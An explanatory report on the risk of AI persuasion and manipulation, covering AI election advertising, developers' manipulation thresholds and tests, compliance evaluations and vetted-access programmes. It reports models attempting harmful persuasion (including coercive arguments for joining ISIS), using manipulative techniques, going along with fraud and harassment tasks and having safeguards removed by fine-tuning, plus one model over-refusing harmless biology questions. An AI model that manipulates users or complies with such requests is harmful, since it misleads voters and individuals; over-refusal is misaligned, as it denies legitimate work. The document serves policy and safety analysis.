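Campaigns themselves were the most visible users of AI in the US midterm elections of November 2026. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, counted 220 AI-generated advertisements worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). One showed a Republican candidate for governor in a fabricated embrace with Hillary Clinton. Walker's *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads* (2026) reports that most of the advertisements came from Republican campaigns and put Democratic opponents in fictional scenes. The increase in spending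 shows that campaigns adopted the technology quickly, but not that the advertisements won votes or worked better than conventional attack advertisements would have.

Campaigns also began using chatbots to talk to voters. Bayar (2026), in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters*, warns that the chatbots could give voters false information or make promises the campaign does not endorse. These chatbots are the closest real counterpart to the laboratory experiments, because they argue openly and at length with anyone who replies. A field trial would be more informative than another paid survey, since it would show how many voters reply.

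### Whether people recognise fabricated recordings, and what labels change

Bengio and colleagues describe a study that found people are poor at spotting AI-generated video, even with warning labels. Chatbots may not be much help. The Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, tested popular ones between February and August 2026. Ahmed, who worked on the study, reports that they consistently disputed election conspiracy theories, but that most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had generated the content themselves.

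Hackenburg and colleagues cite recent research that found video only slightly more persuasive than text in political messages. But such research compares two ways of delivering a message. A fabricated recording of a candidate taking a bribe would supply apparent evidence that no written argument could, so the small difference between formats is of little use in estimating the damage it would do.

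Labels do little to make an argument less persuasive, but a label saying that a recording is artificial removes its value as evidence if viewers notice and believe it. Some harms occur even when labels work. For example, a woman whose colleagues share a fake sexual picture of her suffers whether or not they know it is fake.

Warnings about a chatbot's motives may be more useful than labels on its messages. Velez and colleagues cite two 2026 studies in which chatbots were less persuasive to people who saw the model as politically biased or had received a short lesson about AI. A persuader with something to hide would not volunteer such a warning, so someone else would have to give it.

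Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, reports experts' concern that voters will begin to doubt genuine recordings. A politician caught on camera could then claim the footage was AI-generated, and that excuse would become more plausible as more people learned about the technology.

### A severe risk or an exaggerated one?

People who see a severe risk can point to the large, repeated finding that current models change opinions more than skilled professionals do in written conversations. Models also have unlimited time for these conversations, and they can get people to give money and sign petitions. Velez and colleagues accept that even the tiny effect of covert persuasion could matter in a close election. Reaching voters may also become easier. Xinhua describes a survey in which about two in five US voters had received election information through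 an AI search summary, although only 1% considered AI their most credible source. Hackenburg and colleagues add that if every campaign relied on the same few models, the companies that build them would gain influence by deciding which positions the models will argue for.

Sceptics accept the laboratory results but doubt that many people will sit through the conversations. Most influence operations have struggled to find an audience, most effects shrink within months, and rival campaigns can use the same tools. Persuasion can also do good. Across nine trials, conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 standard deviations on average, a larger effect than the open conversation about basic income had.

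The sceptics have the better evidence on general-purpose chatbots that secretly try to steer their users, since the only long field experiment found little effect. Their case is weaker for chatbots that people seek out and talk to for hours, such as artificial companions, because these experiments did not cover them. Neither view gives much support to restricting access as the main remedy. AI companies, social networks and well-funded campaigns are best placed to reach millions of people, and an AI company that wanted to influence its own users would already have the model, so limits on release would not stop it.

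## Can a developer set a threshold for dangerous persuasion?

Even if withholding a persuasive model achieves little, a developer could decide in advance how persuasive a model may become before it needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI began grading its models' persuasiveness in December 2023 but dropped the category in April 2025. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025.

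### Why OpenAI stopped grading persuasion

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covered cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, models that act on their own, and persuasion. OpenAI graded each danger as low, medium, high or critical. A model with a "medium" grade for persuasion could write content about as persuasive as typical human writing, such as a news article. A "critical" model could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI would release a model only if its grade was medium or lower once safeguards were in place.

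One OpenAI test compared its models' arguments with human replies from a Reddit forum where users ask others to change their minds. In January 2025 the company placed several models between the 80th and 90th percentiles of the human writers. It still rated them medium risk, because it was looking for clearly superhuman results, above the 95th percentile.

If OpenAI had kept the grades, it would probably have had to face that question soon. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI models changed opinions more than elite debaters did, a level well above that of typical human writing. A strict reading of the scale might have kept ordinary chatbots off the market unless safeguards lowered their grade. It is hard to think of a safeguard that would make a chatbot less persuasive without making it worse at explaining things.

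Under the April 2025 framework, OpenAI tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria. The harm must be plausible, and OpenAI must be able to measure the ability that would cause it. It must also be severe, which for OpenAI means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It must be "net new", meaning that people could not already cause it on that scale or at that cost with older tools. It must either happen instantly or be impossible to remedy.

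A biological attack meets these criteria fairly easily, but persuasion fits several of them poorly. Propagandists worked without AI for a long time, and a change in public opinion is hard to express in deaths or dollars. The last criterion seems to be the biggest obstacle, because an influence campaign usually takes weeks or months, which gives others time to expose it. But a slow campaign can still have a permanent result. If it decides an election, nobody can rerun the vote even if researchers later discover what happened.

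OpenAI now addresses persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. Fortune magazine collected reactions to the change that April. Oren Etzioni, founder of an organisation that fought manipulated media, called the change a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming, and wondered whether OpenAI was putting revenue first. Courtney Radsch, a technology policy researcher, argued that persuasion could be especially dangerous for children, people who know little about AI, and people in authoritarian states.

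Fortune also spoke to a safety researcher outside OpenAI, who asked not to be named and thought the change was reasonable. He said persuasion was hard to evaluate before release and less clearly defined than the danger of a biological or cyber attack. He thought a company could deal with it through its terms of service.

This defence is fairly strong for a hosted chatbot. OpenAI has closed the accounts of several influence operations, and an account's behaviour over weeks is better evidence of manipulation than any single message. The defence is weaker for models that people can download. OpenAI published the weights of two language models, gpt-oss, in August 2025, four months after it dropped the persuasion category. Before releasing them, it fine-tuned the larger one to see how dangerous an attacker could make it in biology and cybersecurity, but it ran no equivalent test for persuasion.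 It also cannot monitor what people do with their copies.

### What Google's threshold covers

Google DeepMind (2025) announced its threshold that September. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) described the new category as covering models persuasive enough to change users' beliefs. Chatbots already do this in experiments, but the threshold is much higher. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, a model crosses it when it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and severe harm could reasonably result.

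The same document sets thresholds for two other kinds of misuse. For each, it recommends how well developers should protect a model's weights from theft and explains why.

| Risk | What the model can do at the threshold | Reasons for the recommended protection |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Help people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Some of these weapons are hard to defend against, so a leak could be very damaging, but the people who would gain most are unlikely to be skilled thieves |
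| Cyber attacks | Help enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on that scale | States might want the model, but automated defences and social adaptation would reduce the damage |
| Harmful manipulation | Change beliefs and behaviour enough to add expected harm on that scale | The "lower velocity of harm scenarios" and the "viability of social defenses" count against costly security |

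All three recommendations call for the same level of security, which is meant to stop insiders and well-funded criminals but not necessarily a determined state. At least on paper, Google therefore protects a manipulative model as strongly as one that could help with a biological weapon.

Google's reasoning about manipulation closely resembles OpenAI's last criterion, since both companies treat slow harm, and the chance to respond to it, as grounds for doing less. OpenAI's criteria lead it to leave persuasion out, whereas Google keeps the category but rules out the most expensive security. They disagree mostly about whether a danger has to be sudden before a company tests for it.

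It is uncertain how much the social defences can do, because warning labels have helped little and few voters will have had a lesson about AI.

Google DeepMind calls the manipulation threshold "exploratory" and expects it may change substantially. It has also set a lower level for biological and similar weapons, which applies when an attack could do significant but not severe harm. It has no such level for manipulation, although it may add more levels. A model that helped fraudsters take the savings of several thousand people might fall into this gap, depending on how Google judged severity.

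### What happens when a model reaches it

Under the framework, Google can still release a model that crosses a threshold. It would first develop safeguards, such as training the model to refuse, monitoring accounts or verifying users, and then test how easily people could get around them. Staff would also write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and an internal governance body would have to approve it before public release. For misuse risks, Google does not require this approval if only its own staff use the model.

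The threshold and the release decision use different baselines. The framework measures the harm a model would add against a world without generative AI, so a model can cross the threshold even if its competitors are equally capable. When deciding whether to release the model, however, Google may take those competitors into account. If similar models with weaker safeguards are already public, the framework treats the marginal risk of another one as probably low.

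This is a sensible use of marginal risk, but it weakens the threshold in practice. Several companies tend to release persuasive models at about the same time, some with open weights. The first developer to cross the threshold would face the strictest test, and later ones could argue that a comparable model was already available.

### How Google tested Gemini 3 Pro

Google ran the test on Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a study of 610 people in the UK, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. As in Google's other manipulation studies, some participants talked to a chatbot instructed to persuade them, and the others read flashcards on the same topic.

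Google also gave the chatbot a list of manipulative techniques it could use, to imitate someone misusing the model. Google measured beliefs by asking participants to rate the direction and strength of their opinion as a number before and after using the chatbot. It measured behaviour by whether they were willing to donate to a relevant cause or sign a petition.

Google reported the results as odds ratios, which compare the odds of a change in the chatbot group with the odds in the flashcard group. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. If half the flashcard readers change their minds, their odds are 1 to 1. An odds ratio of 3.6 would then mean odds of 3.6 to 1 for chatbot users, so about 78% of them would change their minds, a difference of 28 percentage points. If 5% of the flashcard readers change their minds, the same ratio would mean that about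 16% of chatbot users do, a difference of 11 points.

On most measures, both Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did significantly better than the flashcards. The difference between the two models was not statistically significant, and the results were not close to the alert threshold. Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the manipulation threshold and released it.

Three months later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reported that the model's highest odds ratio for a change in belief was 3.6, the same as Gemini 3 Pro's and below the alert threshold. The card does not state the threshold, so outsiders cannot tell how close 3.6 is to it.

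Flashcards are a reasonable stand-in for a leaflet or a web page, and they isolate what conversation adds. They are less useful for estimating what a propagandist would gain, because a propagandist could also hire people to argue. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with canvassers and debaters in their experiments, and a company could use a similar group as its baseline, though recruiting one would be slower and more expensive.

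Comparing each model only with the one before could also hide a gradual increase. Google's comparison with flashcards guards against this if the company uses the same cards and measures for every model.

### How small an effect the test could find

A result that is "not significant" may mean that there is no difference, or that the study was too small to find it. The usual calculation shows how large a difference Google's study could reliably detect. In the published comparison, 421 people used the chatbot and 189 read the flashcards. Suppose that half of the flashcard readers would sign a petition. The standard error of the difference between the groups, which is a measure of how much it varies by chance, is then

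√(0.5 × 0.5 × (1/421 + 1/189)) ≈ 0.044, or 4.4 percentage points.

A study has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the conventional 5% significance level if the difference is about 2.8 times the standard error. Here, the difference would have to be roughly 12 percentage points. Google's study was large enough to show that the chatbot clearly outperformed the flashcards, because an odds ratio of 3.6 corresponds to a difference well above 12 points when the base rate is near 50%.

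The study would probably miss the difference if Gemini 3 Pro were several points more persuasive than Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the 421 chatbot users were divided equally between the two models, the study could reliably detect only a gap of about 14 points or more. Even with 421 users for each model, the limit would be about 10. These limits apply best to yes-or-no outcomes such as signing, because a study can detect smaller shifts in opinions measured on a numerical scale.

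Much smaller effects can decide an election. Donald Trump won Wisconsin in 2024 by less than one percentage point. A study would need about 78,000 people, split into two equal groups, to detect a one-point difference reliably. Hackenburg and colleagues have run a study of about that size, but repeating it for every new model would be expensive.

A chatbot's effect on an election depends as much on how many voters discuss the election with it as on how persuasive it is. If a very persuasive chatbot changed the votes of 12 in every 100 people who discussed the election with it, but only 1% of voters did so, it would change 0.12% of votes. A weaker one that changed 1 vote in 100 but reached half of the electorate would change 0.5%.

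Google's test measures a model's effect on each person, but not how many people the model would reach. The threshold's wording allows reach to be considered, since it refers to severe harm, and Google DeepMind lists the scale of a release among the factors it considers when judging safeguards. But it judges safeguards this way only for models that have already reached a threshold. A moderately persuasive assistant with a billion users could stay below the threshold in every test and still influence public opinion more than a highly persuasive one with a thousand users.

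The people who run the service are best placed to see this, because they know how often users discuss politics and what the chatbot tells them. OpenAI's decision to rely on monitoring therefore makes more sense, provided that someone also monitors the company. A pre-release test is better suited to detecting an unusual jump in ability that would let a single operator manipulate most of the people they approached.

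### Why a result can go out of date

Google's procedure could miss an update like the one that made GPT-4o more persuasive. Before releasing a new version of a model, Google DeepMind checks for a material increase in ability, using the model's size, origins and general benchmark scores. It may also run short, automated versions of its safety tests. A study with hundreds of human participants is hard to automate, so the company would normally run one only after the general checks raised a concern. A version with new post-training could look almost the same on those checks but be noticeably more persuasive.

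Simulated users would make repeated testing cheaper, and Google already uses them to count how often its models try to manipulate. Simulated users cannot easily replace people in a test of whether manipulation works, because a chatbot playing a voter may not change its answers for the same reasons that a real voter would.

### How biological and cyber tests compare

Google tests models for biological and similar weapons with a series of tests, each a little closer to a real attack than the last. Google DeepMind gave Gemini 3 Pro multiple-choice questions about laboratory work, then open-ended questions covering different kinds of attacker and equipment. Experts also worked through detailed attack scenarios, trying at each stage to get more help from the model than a person could find on the internet.

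Gemini 3 Pro's answers were mostly accurate but contained little that was new, and lacked the detail an attacker with modest resources would need. Their main benefit was saving time. Outside testers found the same for people with technical training, but reported that less trained users got minimal help or were worse off.

Gemini 3 Pro's scores on the question sets were less reassuring. It improved significantly on one set, especially on questions about cloning genes, and showed no significant change on another about troubleshooting virology experiments. Google treats such questions as a rough signal because they test knowledge that is necessary but not sufficient for an attack.

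For evidence closer to real-world conditions, Google also used early results from a laboratory trial by Panoplia Laboratories. The trial measured how much language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, improved novices' performance on physical tasks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, coordinated the trial and helped fund it. Google still describes the gap between model tests and real-world risk as an open question.

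Tests for cyber attacks are the easiest to score. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges, such as writing code to exploit a known flaw, which was enough to reach the alert threshold. The Gemini 2.5 models had solved 6. Google then tested Gemini 3 Pro on 13 new challenges, each simulating a complete attack, and it could not finish any of them. Google concluded that the model was still below the capability threshold and kept its safeguards in place.

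| Risk | What Google observes directly | What it has to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and similar weapons | Answers to questions, help with planned scenarios, and novices' work in a laboratory | Whether someone could complete a real weapon, and how many people it would harm |
| Cyber attacks | Whether the model breaks into test systems | Whether it could defeat a defended network, and what the attack would cost the victims |
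| Harmful manipulation | Changes in the opinions and actions of real people | Whether the changes would last, how many people would be affected and whether they would be worse off |

The manipulation test is in one respect the most realistic of the three. Researchers cannot ask volunteers to make a pathogen, but they can ask them to talk to a chatbot about a policy and then see whether they sign a petition. The result is harder to interpret, because a signature may be the result of a good argument, while a successful break-in or a working toxin is plainly dangerous in the wrong hands.

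Biological thresholds also depend heavily on judgement. Google at first could not rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had crossed the capability threshold for weapons, but later analysis convinced it that the model had not. The later Gemini 3 Pro had similar or better scores on the question sets, yet it fell below the alert threshold that Deep Think had reached. Between the two assessments, Google had changed its method to focus on real-world harm. The new method may well be an improvement, but the change means that outsiders cannot track risk from one model to the next by which thresholds Google reports. Google still kept its safeguards for weapons as a precaution.

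Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3.1 Pro, in its most powerful reasoning mode, gave "highly accurate and actionable" information on these weapons, but that the information was still incomplete at critical stages. In cybersecurity, the model was more capable than Gemini 3 Pro and again exceeded the alert threshold. Only the manipulation result did not change, with the same highest odds ratio for both models. Persuasiveness may have levelled off between these two closely related models, or the test may be too coarse to detect a change.

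Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) gives manipulation 15 pages, more than it gives to either weapons or cyber attacks. A later part describes tests of how well Google's safeguards cover dangerous requests and resist attempts to get round them, with sections on cyber attacks and on chemical and biological harm, but none on manipulation. This may be because manipulative requests are hard to define. A filter can look for questions about culturing a virus, but an operator who wants to mislead voters can ask for something that resembles an ordinary campaign speech.

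### Whether a model agrees to persuade

A capability test does not measure whether a model will comply with a harmful request. FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, has tested this separately with its Attempt to Persuade Eval. The evaluation prompts a model to persuade someone of a claim or a course of action and records whether it tries, not whether anyone is convinced.

In 2025, many leading models attempted harmful persuasion when asked. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro alternated between sympathetic and coercive arguments when asked to persuade a user to join the terrorist group ISIS. FAR.AI also found that people could bypass a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it.

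How often models tried to persuade depended heavily on the topic. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) reports that in results from August 2025, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Opus and two Gemini models tried almost every time on controversial political topics and conspiracy theories. They tried less often when the topic was unambiguously harmful.

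By February 2026, the companies' models had come to respond differently to persuasion requests. Kowal and colleagues found that the newest GPT and Claude models almost never complied on extreme topics such as radicalisation and child sexual abuse, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request to persuade, even without tricks.

Google had found this same model to be below its manipulation threshold. The two findings are compatible because Google mainly tested how well the model manipulates, while FAR.AI tested whether it refuses. Google relies on the first measure because the threshold concerns deliberate misuse, and someone misusing a model will tell it to manipulate. That is a good reason when judging what the model could do without safeguards. But once a model is public, its willingness to manipulate matters a great deal, because a refusal is often all that prevents a casual user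 from getting the output.

Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, both when told to persuade and when asked only to help someone reach a decision. It found no evidence that this made the model more effective, and said it would keep monitoring the behaviour and look into further safeguards. The increase did not count towards the threshold, which is based on results. People might still object to a chatbot trying to frighten them into a decision, even if the attempt failed.

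Evidence from outside testers engaged by Google looks more favourable to Gemini 3 Pro. They sent it about 75,000 prompts on subjects including extremism and harm to democracy, and found a low overall rate of overtly harmful answers. But their prompts may not have demanded persuasion outright, as FAR.AI's did. The testers also used an automated classifier, which might not flag a politely worded case for joining an extremist group as overtly harmful.

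The improvement in GPT and Claude shows that developers can, within a few months, make models refuse the worst requests. In this respect chatbots are easier to restrict than genomic models. But the approach works only where almost everyone agrees that persuasion would be wrong. Few people would want a chatbot to refuse to argue for or against a carbon tax, and an influence operation can rely mostly on requests like these.

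### What other developers measure

xAI tests its models for harmful manipulation, but with a much simpler method than Google's. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports the results of a word game called MakeMeSay, which OpenAI devised. One model has a secret codeword and 15 turns of conversation in which to get another model to say it. The first model loses if it says the word itself or if its opponent guesses the word. Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games, compared with 13% for Grok 4.

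xAI concluded from this that Grok 4.20 did not pose significant risks from advanced persuasion. The result supports very little. Winning requires a model to steer a conversation without giving itself away, which has some connection with manipulation, but no person takes part and nobody's beliefs change. The opponent was a version of Grok 3 Mini, a small model from the same company. A model could be bad at this game and still be very good at producing the streams of factual claims that moved opinions in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

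The same document covers biology more thoroughly, giving results on five tests with human scores for comparison on each. Grok 4.20 scored 54% on the virology test, for instance, against 22% for people. In response to such results, xAI added filters that block requests for restricted biological and chemical knowledge. The document gives no human score for the word game and describes no filter for manipulation.

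xAI's other tests contain more relevant information. In one, the company gave Grok explicitly malicious tasks to carry out using software tools, including fraud and harassment, and the model went along with 30% of them. In another, Grok 4.20 cooperated with misuse in 32% of cases when its standing instructions encouraged it to, compared with 16% for Grok 4. xAI explains this as a side effect of better obedience to instructions. The change would suit someone running a network of fake accounts, because that person writes the instructions.

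Anthropic and Meta set no comparable threshold in their 2024 and 2025 safety policies. In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic recognised that highly persuasive models could be dangerous, but said it did not understand the ability well enough to make commitments about it. Meta's framework of February 2025 covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. Like OpenAI, Meta chose which dangers to cover partly by whether the harm would be immediate or irreversible.

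Developers that follow the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must assess harmful manipulation as one of the risks of their models, but the code does not give them a common test. One safety report can rely on a word game between two chatbots and another on a study of 610 people. A reader who compares only the conclusions would see that both models passed, but not that the tests were different.

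## Who gets in under vetted access, and could it work for persuasion?

A developer that considers a model too dangerous to release publicly can still offer it to people it trusts. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each gave vetted users access to their strongest cybersecurity tools, and Anthropic and OpenAI did the same for biology, but none of these programmes covers persuasion.

### Anthropic's Claude Mythos

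When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in early April 2026, it warned that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave the model only to members of Project Glasswing, a consortium set up to repair important software before attackers had a comparable tool. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports nearly 50 launch partners. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* lists Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among them.

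Amazon's cloud business, AWS, hosted the model only for organisations on an initial allow-list. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) explains that internet-critical companies and open-source maintainers came first because their software affects hundreds of millions of people. A single fix to that software could protect many users who never had access to the model.

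Anthropic then added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries to Project Glasswing, but gave the next version, Mythos 5, to only a small group of partners. That version became unavailable when the US government intervened in June 2026, and Anthropic later restored it for a set of US organisations with the government's approval. In September, Mythos 5.1 was still limited to organisations in the United States, according to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos* (2026).

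Anthropic now admits people by profession. Security teams apply through its Cyber Verification Program and biologists through its Life Sciences Verification Program. *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the product page for the current version, names these groups but not the evidence applicants must supply, so outsiders cannot easily judge how strict the checks are.

Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2, which is open to the public. Anthropic developed safeguards that block or limit Fable's performance in risky areas so that it could release Mythos-level abilities more broadly. Scientists without special access lose very little, at least on one test of scientific research tasks, where Mythos scored 75.3% and Fable 74.6%. Anthropic attributes the gap to the safeguards.

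Anthropic still monitors approved users and by default keeps their data for 30 days to look for misuse. Eligible security teams whose contracts bar Anthropic from storing their data can keep that arrangement for now. Anthropic is preparing a replacement that would run automated checks on prompts and answers stored in the customer's own systems.

### OpenAI's programmes for security and biology

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. Individuals who proved their identity with a photograph of a government document, processed by the outside company Persona, could use OpenAI's models for security work with fewer interruptions. In April, OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version fine-tuned for defensive work, and extended the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted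 researchers* reports that this version refuses fewer legitimate requests and can analyse compiled software without its source code.

The expansion reflected a shift in OpenAI's efforts away from restricting what its models could do and towards verifying who used the most sensitive abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). OpenAI wanted the tools to be "as widely available as possible while preventing misuse". But people who wanted the strongest tools still had to submit a further application, so Willison (2026), in *14th April 2026*, doubted that the programme was as open as OpenAI's talk of democratising access implied.

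OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber* compares how GPT-5.5 responds when ordinary and vetted users ask it to demonstrate an attack on a critical flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. React's developers had already made the flaw public. For an ordinary user, the model either flags the conversation or declines to write the attack and offers something safer, such as a program that checks whether a website runs a vulnerable version. For a vetted user, it builds a vulnerable server and the code to attack it. A security team could use this code to confirm that a repair works, but a criminal could use it to attack someone else's server.

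OpenAI also wants to see how approved customers use these abilities. VPN Central's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations* reports that some of the abilities may come with extra limits for customers whose data OpenAI does not retain.

Two days after GPT-5.4-Cyber, OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, a life sciences model that can help analyse proteins, plan experiments and work out why a laboratory procedure failed. Its first customers included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna. To get access, an organisation must work on improving human health, conduct legitimate research, and have strong security and governance controls, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026).

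According to OpenAI's *Request access*, an organisation applies by filling in a form, which a member of OpenAI's staff reviews. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* states that a subscription does not automatically give access, and that only approved users within an organisation may use the model. This is much closer to real vetting than X's decision to restrict Grok's image generation to paying customers.

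### Google's Fairwind Program

Google opened its Fairwind Program on 2 September 2026 with a small security model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, and more than 650 partners. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026), by a Google vice president, says the company gave access first to governments, operators of essential services such as hospitals and energy networks, and technology companies whose software many others rely on. Flynn's reason was that defenders needed time to strengthen their systems before attackers could exploit the new abilities.

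Google's published rules are more detailed than the other companies'. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes background checks on each applicant's security history and record of ethical conduct. Members may give access only to their own cybersecurity, incident response or penetration testing staff. (Penetration testers attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses.) Members must also protect these employees' logins, track what they do with the model, and not share or resell access. Members may carry out dual-use tasks such as simulated attacks and malware analysis, but only for defence or academic research.

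At the end of September, Google gave members a much stronger model, Gemini 4 Argon, without its usual cyber guardrails. Paying developers and subscribers to Google's most expensive consumer plan were due to get access next. *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Google was still adjusting the guardrails with feedback from early testers and strengthening its safeguards against cyber attacks and weapons. Wider release depended, as with Mythos and Fable, on building a safer version for people the company had not vetted.

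Monitoring continues in the version without guardrails. Riley (2026), in *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders*, describes separate monitors that follow Argon's reasoning and actions and can stop it if it goes beyond what the user intended. These monitors would help less against an approved employee who intended the harm than against a misbehaving model, so Google also depends on its members to supervise their own staff.

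With early access to Argon, the security company Wiz found a critical flaw in software that hospitals around the world use. The flaw exposed sensitive personal information, and earlier models had missed it. Zorz notes that Google did not say whether anyone had patched it, and early access protects patients only if someone does so before the head start ends.

### Sorting requests by their content

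These programmes mainly decide who gets access. Developers also have to decide which requests to answer, and the simplest way is to judge the content of each one. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) does this for biology by sorting 542 test questions, written by 15 specialists, into three tiers.

| Tier | Questions | Examples | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | How to obtain live high-risk pathogens or evade checks on DNA orders | Nobody except specially vetted people who test safeguards |
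| Biomedical dual-use research | 149 | Detailed methods for engineering viruses or measuring how much of a pathogen is present | Verified scientists whose institutions oversee their work |
| Related Biology | 144 | Harmless biology, and widely known facts about risky subjects | Everyone |

They put the questions to 52 language models as an ordinary user would, so a model should have refused the first two tiers and answered the third. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the questions it should have refused, while DeepSeek-V3.1 refused only 5.6%. But Sonnet also refused almost a quarter of the harmless questions, mostly those on subjects close to dangerous ones, whereas most models answered over 98% of them. The test recorded only whether a model gave a substantive answer, so a high refusal score does not measure how much danger the refusals prevented.

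Developers can improve on this trade-off. When Marshall and colleagues repeated the test in July, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 73.5% of the dangerous questions, up from 45.5% in its first run, and answered nearly as many harmless ones as before. GPT-5.5's refusal rate for dangerous questions fell by 15 percentage points. Nearly all the models failed on one dangerous subject, which the team has not named for safety reasons.

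In the middle tier, the right response depends on whether the user is a scientist as well as on the content. Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that users could share or fake their credentials, and that confirming someone's identity is easier than confirming their intentions. For this tier, BioTIER specifies when a developer should check the user but not how.

### Judging the user together with the content

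*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes a way to combine the two. Its main example is a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine developer needs to know this, but so might someone who wants a virus to escape the immune system, and both could ask in exactly the same words. An attacker could also split an obviously harmful request into several ordinary questions like this one, and a filter that checked each question separately would let them all through.

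Suppose the Senegalese virologist from the earlier example asks this question. The model begins an answer, and a classifier assigns the answer to a category. In Wybitul's illustration, viral surface proteins are a high-risk category, so the system checks whether her account has a biosafety certificate. If it does, she gets the answer; otherwise, the system refuses and tells her which certificate she needs. A question about gene-editing protocols would require only proof of identity, and one about basic biology would require nothing. When the classifier is unsure, the system could let the answer through but log it for review.

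Identity checks cost under $2 per user and give investigators a name if something goes wrong. A certificate adds evidence that the virologist can handle dangerous material responsibly. Neither shows what she will do with the answer, so the scheme works by making access harder for people without credentials.

Under BioTIER, anyone could probably get the answer to this question, because it asks for general knowledge about a risky subject. Wybitul is stricter because attackers could combine many such answers. The two schemes could therefore use the same technology and still treat the virologist differently. Under either scheme, somebody has to decide how much ordinary science should require a check.

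Wybitul estimates that the burden on users would be small. Even a badly calibrated system that required verification for every question about pathogens would affect about 0.85% of all queries. A developer could also ask for verification only where its model would otherwise refuse, so no legitimate user would be worse off. The proposal is still theoretical, since nobody has tested whether a classifier can reliably sort answers into these categories.

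### Does persuasion have a profession to check?

In both biology and cyber defence, applicants have evidence that a company can check. A virologist has an employer, publications and perhaps a certificate. A penetration tester has a contract with the system's owner, which is even better evidence because the owner is the one an attack would harm and has agreed to the test.

Some people also persuade for a living, in advertising, public relations or politics, but most people who want help with persuasion do not. They have everyday reasons, such as writing to a landlord about the heating, asking for donations to a small charity, or campaigning for a crossing outside their child's school. They have no qualification to show, so a system that required one would turn away most of its lawful users.

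Professional standing is also weak evidence of honesty in persuasion. The man who arranged the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire was a political consultant. The Russian state media employees who used Claude to write scripts could have proved they worked for a broadcaster. In the 2026 midterms, the advertisements that put opponents in fictional scenes came mostly from campaigns that would have passed any check that they were real campaigns. Unlike a biologist who builds a weapon, a campaign that misleads voters is still pursuing the usual aim of its field, which is to win an election.

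Sorting by content works no better. A message telling voters that their polling station has moved to the library on Green Street is a public service if it is true and comes from the election office. If it is false, the same words could keep people from voting, and could affect far more of them if a thousand fake accounts post it. A chatbot often cannot confirm a local fact like this, and an identity check could show that the user works for the election office but not that the message is accurate. Only someone watching the accounts would see how widely it had spread.

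A developer that applied Wybitul's method here would need to define a category to restrict, and "messages about voting" would include the election office, newspapers and volunteers who drive people to the polls. The main difficulty is deciding what to require of these people, because someone who wants help with a letter about a local ballot measure is entitled to take part in the vote without any training or institutional backing. The number of people affected is less of a problem. By the figures that Velez and colleagues cite, elections and voting come up in a smaller share of US conversations with Claude than the share of queries that the strictest version of the biology rule would affect.

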